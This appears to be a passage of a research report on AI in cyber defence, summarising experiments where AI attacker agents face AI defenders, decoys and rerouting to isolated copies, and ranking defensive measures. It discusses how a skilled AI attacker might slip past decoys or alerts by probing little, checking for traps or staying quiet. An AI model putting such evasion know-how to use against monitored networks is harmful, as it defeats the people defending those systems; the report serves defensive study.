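- Cyber Shield, with £60 million for its first phase, will place AI agents inside organisations, at first to detect and block attacks.

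Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC imagines pairs of agents, one looking for weaknesses and the other defending against them, that might not need a person to step in. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, also proposes using AI to harden systems and detect threats.

Chismon's argument is strong for automated response and fairly weak for finding flaws. A defender can let a model attack a copy of a system, where the model gets the same clear signal an attacker would and can't interrupt anybody's work. The defender can also give the model the source code and network plans, which most attackers don't have. AISI found a serious flaw in its own research platform in roughly this way.

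Defenders also have to fix the flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. Each customer still has to install the fixes, and the NCSC finds that even state-linked attackers often get in through weaknesses that already have patches. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can install fixes, the backlog grows. A published fix can also show attackers where to look. Defenders may therefore have a real advantage but be unable to use much of it because of their own procedures. The NCSC says that the advantage "is not a given".

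Chismon suggests that organisations can still use AI, beginning with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. They can judge other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reversibility is probably the most useful test for automated response, because an organisation can tolerate a false alarm more easily if the resulting action soon reverses itself.

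### Experiments with decoys and AI defenders

Few experiments have tested whether monitoring, decoys or automated response stop AI attackers. The four below used practice networks and applications, and none tested a leading model of late 2026 against a human security team.

| Study and target | Defence | Attacker's success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, networks of 6 and 30 machines | AI defender, in its best arrangement | All flags | No flags |
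| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, military intelligence network | AI defender | 16 machines | 0 |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, company network | AI defender | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 |
| Roh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 on web applications | Decoys and rerouting | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, Artex on the same applications | Decoys and rerouting | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, Artex on new applications | Decoys and rerouting | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
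| Ghifiardi, a small model on one application | Removing the weakness | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ghifiardi, a small model on one application | Replacing the weakness with a decoy | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

#### AI defenders inside a network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) comes closest to testing an active defender against a planner. An AI attacker tried to get through practice networks, first with no active defender and then while AI agents strengthened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded. The researchers tried one defender at a point the attacker would probably have to pass, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender with full control of all the machines. Across the scenarios, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% without the defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. On the company network, the defenders also made the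 attacker advance about three times more slowly.

A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had, but the early detection didn't help because the model responded badly. It didn't change the passwords that the attacker could use, and it locked itself out, so the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Results from the same model somewhat support the view that defenders have an advantage. On the open-source practice networks, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended as well as Opus 4.6. Defending may need less skill when the defender has full access to the machines and can strengthen them in a few minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite an earlier study of attack-and-defence contests that found no significant difference between AI attackers and AI defenders.

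Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes security AI, and others for a company that sells cyber ranges, so both companies have an interest in the result. A bigger problem is that the study scored defenders only by the flags or machines the attacker took. A defender that made the network unusable for its staff would have lost no points, so the experiment can't answer Chismon's main objection. It also doesn't separate the benefit of strengthening the machines from the benefit of responding to the attack.

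#### Moving an attacker to a copy

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for single web applications. They had Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's source code and plan a set of fake pages and fake passwords. A program then watched every visitor. If a visitor used one of the fakes, or sent suspicious input to a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky, the program sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. Planning cost a median of about $2 per application.

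The program typically identified Artex, the scaffold that the FBI had warned about, after five or six requests and in under 30 seconds. Artex's attacks still worked on 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones, but only on the copy. This kind of defence is attractive when nobody knows how good the attacker's model is, because greater skill at exploiting weaknesses doesn't help an attacker who is exploiting a copy.

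However, the defence depends on catching the attacker early, which might be harder with a good planner. The plan had marked the vulnerable part in only 22 of 39 applications. In the others, the decoys worked because Artex probed widely before it got to the flaw. A model that went almost straight to the flaw might reach the real system before it touched a decoy. Opus 4.8 got through five times and never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, whereas Artex reported one as genuine in 30 of 110. The two attackers differed in several ways, so this is only weak evidence that decoys work less well against better models.

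Roh and colleagues ran each combination once and didn't compare their system with blocking the same visitors. Some Artex runs were invalid, so the result of 0 in 40 rests on 31 valid runs. The program could always identify the attacker's requests, but a real attacker could change address and start again as a new visitor. Letting the attacker keep a path to the real flaw seems to be a mistake. In AgentTrap, another system Roh and colleagues describe, decoys sat beside the real flaw and reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

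#### What decoys add to ordinary precautions

In a first trial, *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) placed decoys beside a real weakness, a page that leaked a working access key. The attacking model ignored all the decoys, took the key and copied the protected records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions. The model stole the records every time when the leak was in place, and never when the page was removed or offered a fake key instead. With the fake key, the system also identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The decoy therefore added detection, but no measurable prevention beyond what removing the leak achieved. Because the samples were small, the attack's true success rate against either defence could still be as high as 16%. The model was also very small, with 4 billion parameters, and its instructions included where to look.

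In another test, on a cloud system, the use of a decoy login triggered the response. The system refused the attacker's next attempt to take the records within about 0.3 seconds, which is fast enough for any attack described so far, and all 100 of a legitimate user's requests went through. But in a separate test, a legitimate AI agent that already had the right key used the fake one instead and lost its access. Decoys rely on honest users having no reason to touch them, and this becomes less true as companies use AI agents on their own networks. Ghifiardi limited the damage by making each cut-off last 15 minutes, which meets Chismon's test of reversibility.

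Decoys can also waste an attacker's time. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), led by the same researcher as Incalmo, found that language-model attackers in simulated networks spent 88% to 92% of their commands on decoy machines. In its wider tests, one layered set of decoys delayed attackers by 3% to 49%, depending on the attacker's strategy. On a monitored network, every command sent to a decoy also gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder.

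### Which measures hold up if the profile is wrong

An organisation can't be sure how well its attackers' models plan, and their ability may change within months. It makes sense to prefer measures that keep most of their value whether those models plan well or badly. The measures below are listed from most to least dependable, but this order is a judgement because no experiment has compared them.

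| Measure | If attackers plan badly | If attackers plan well |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Removing systems, accounts and connections that nobody needs | Removes easy openings | Removes routes, including unnoticed ones |
| 2. Separating systems and limiting what each account can open | Contains the few who get in | Slows the search and limits the loss |
| 3. Practised response and tested backups | Seldom needed | Essential, but can't undo the theft of secrets |
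| 4. Passkeys and other strong logins | Stop the reuse of stolen passwords | Close some routes, but not those that avoid the login |
| 5. Patching within hours | Stops most attempts | Doesn't stop unknown flaws or bad settings |
| 6. Decoys in the attacker's path | Catch wide probing quickly | May miss a model that probes little or checks for traps |
| 7. Response by AI without human approval | Can keep up with many attempts | May be the only response fast enough, but a mistake could be costly |
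| 8. Alerts for noisy behaviour | Catch most current attacks | Miss an attacker who has learned to be quiet |

Removing servers comes first because it doesn't depend on any guess about the attacker. No model can break into a server that the organisation has switched off, but a skilled enough attacker could get past any other measure.

Separation may fail to stop an attacker, as it did with both Astra models on Zero Energy. But the work took the models many hours, which would have given defenders on a staffed network time to respond. This is also why practised response comes third, since the delay from separation helps only if defenders are ready to use it. Backups need separation too, because a good planner may look for them and destroy them first.

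Alerts for noisy behaviour rank last even though they may be the most useful measure against the attacks of autumn 2026. Their value depends on attackers staying noisy, and the next popular scaffold could make them quieter. The alerts may not work well even now, since a basic commercial system missed the agents on AISI's research platform. AI that responds without approval ranks low mainly because there is little evidence on it, and it could move up quickly if somebody tested it on a network with real users.

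The order gives little guidance on what to do first. An organisation that has just learned of a serious flaw in its internet-facing software should patch it immediately and redesign its network later. The higher measures also vary in how much work they take. Deleting unused accounts is easy, but separating the systems of an old hospital or factory could take years.

Defenders who overestimate attackers' models would waste some of that money, though less than one might expect. A company targeted by a state or a skilled criminal group already faces good human planners, so it would need separation and a practised response even if models never learned to find a route through a network by themselves.
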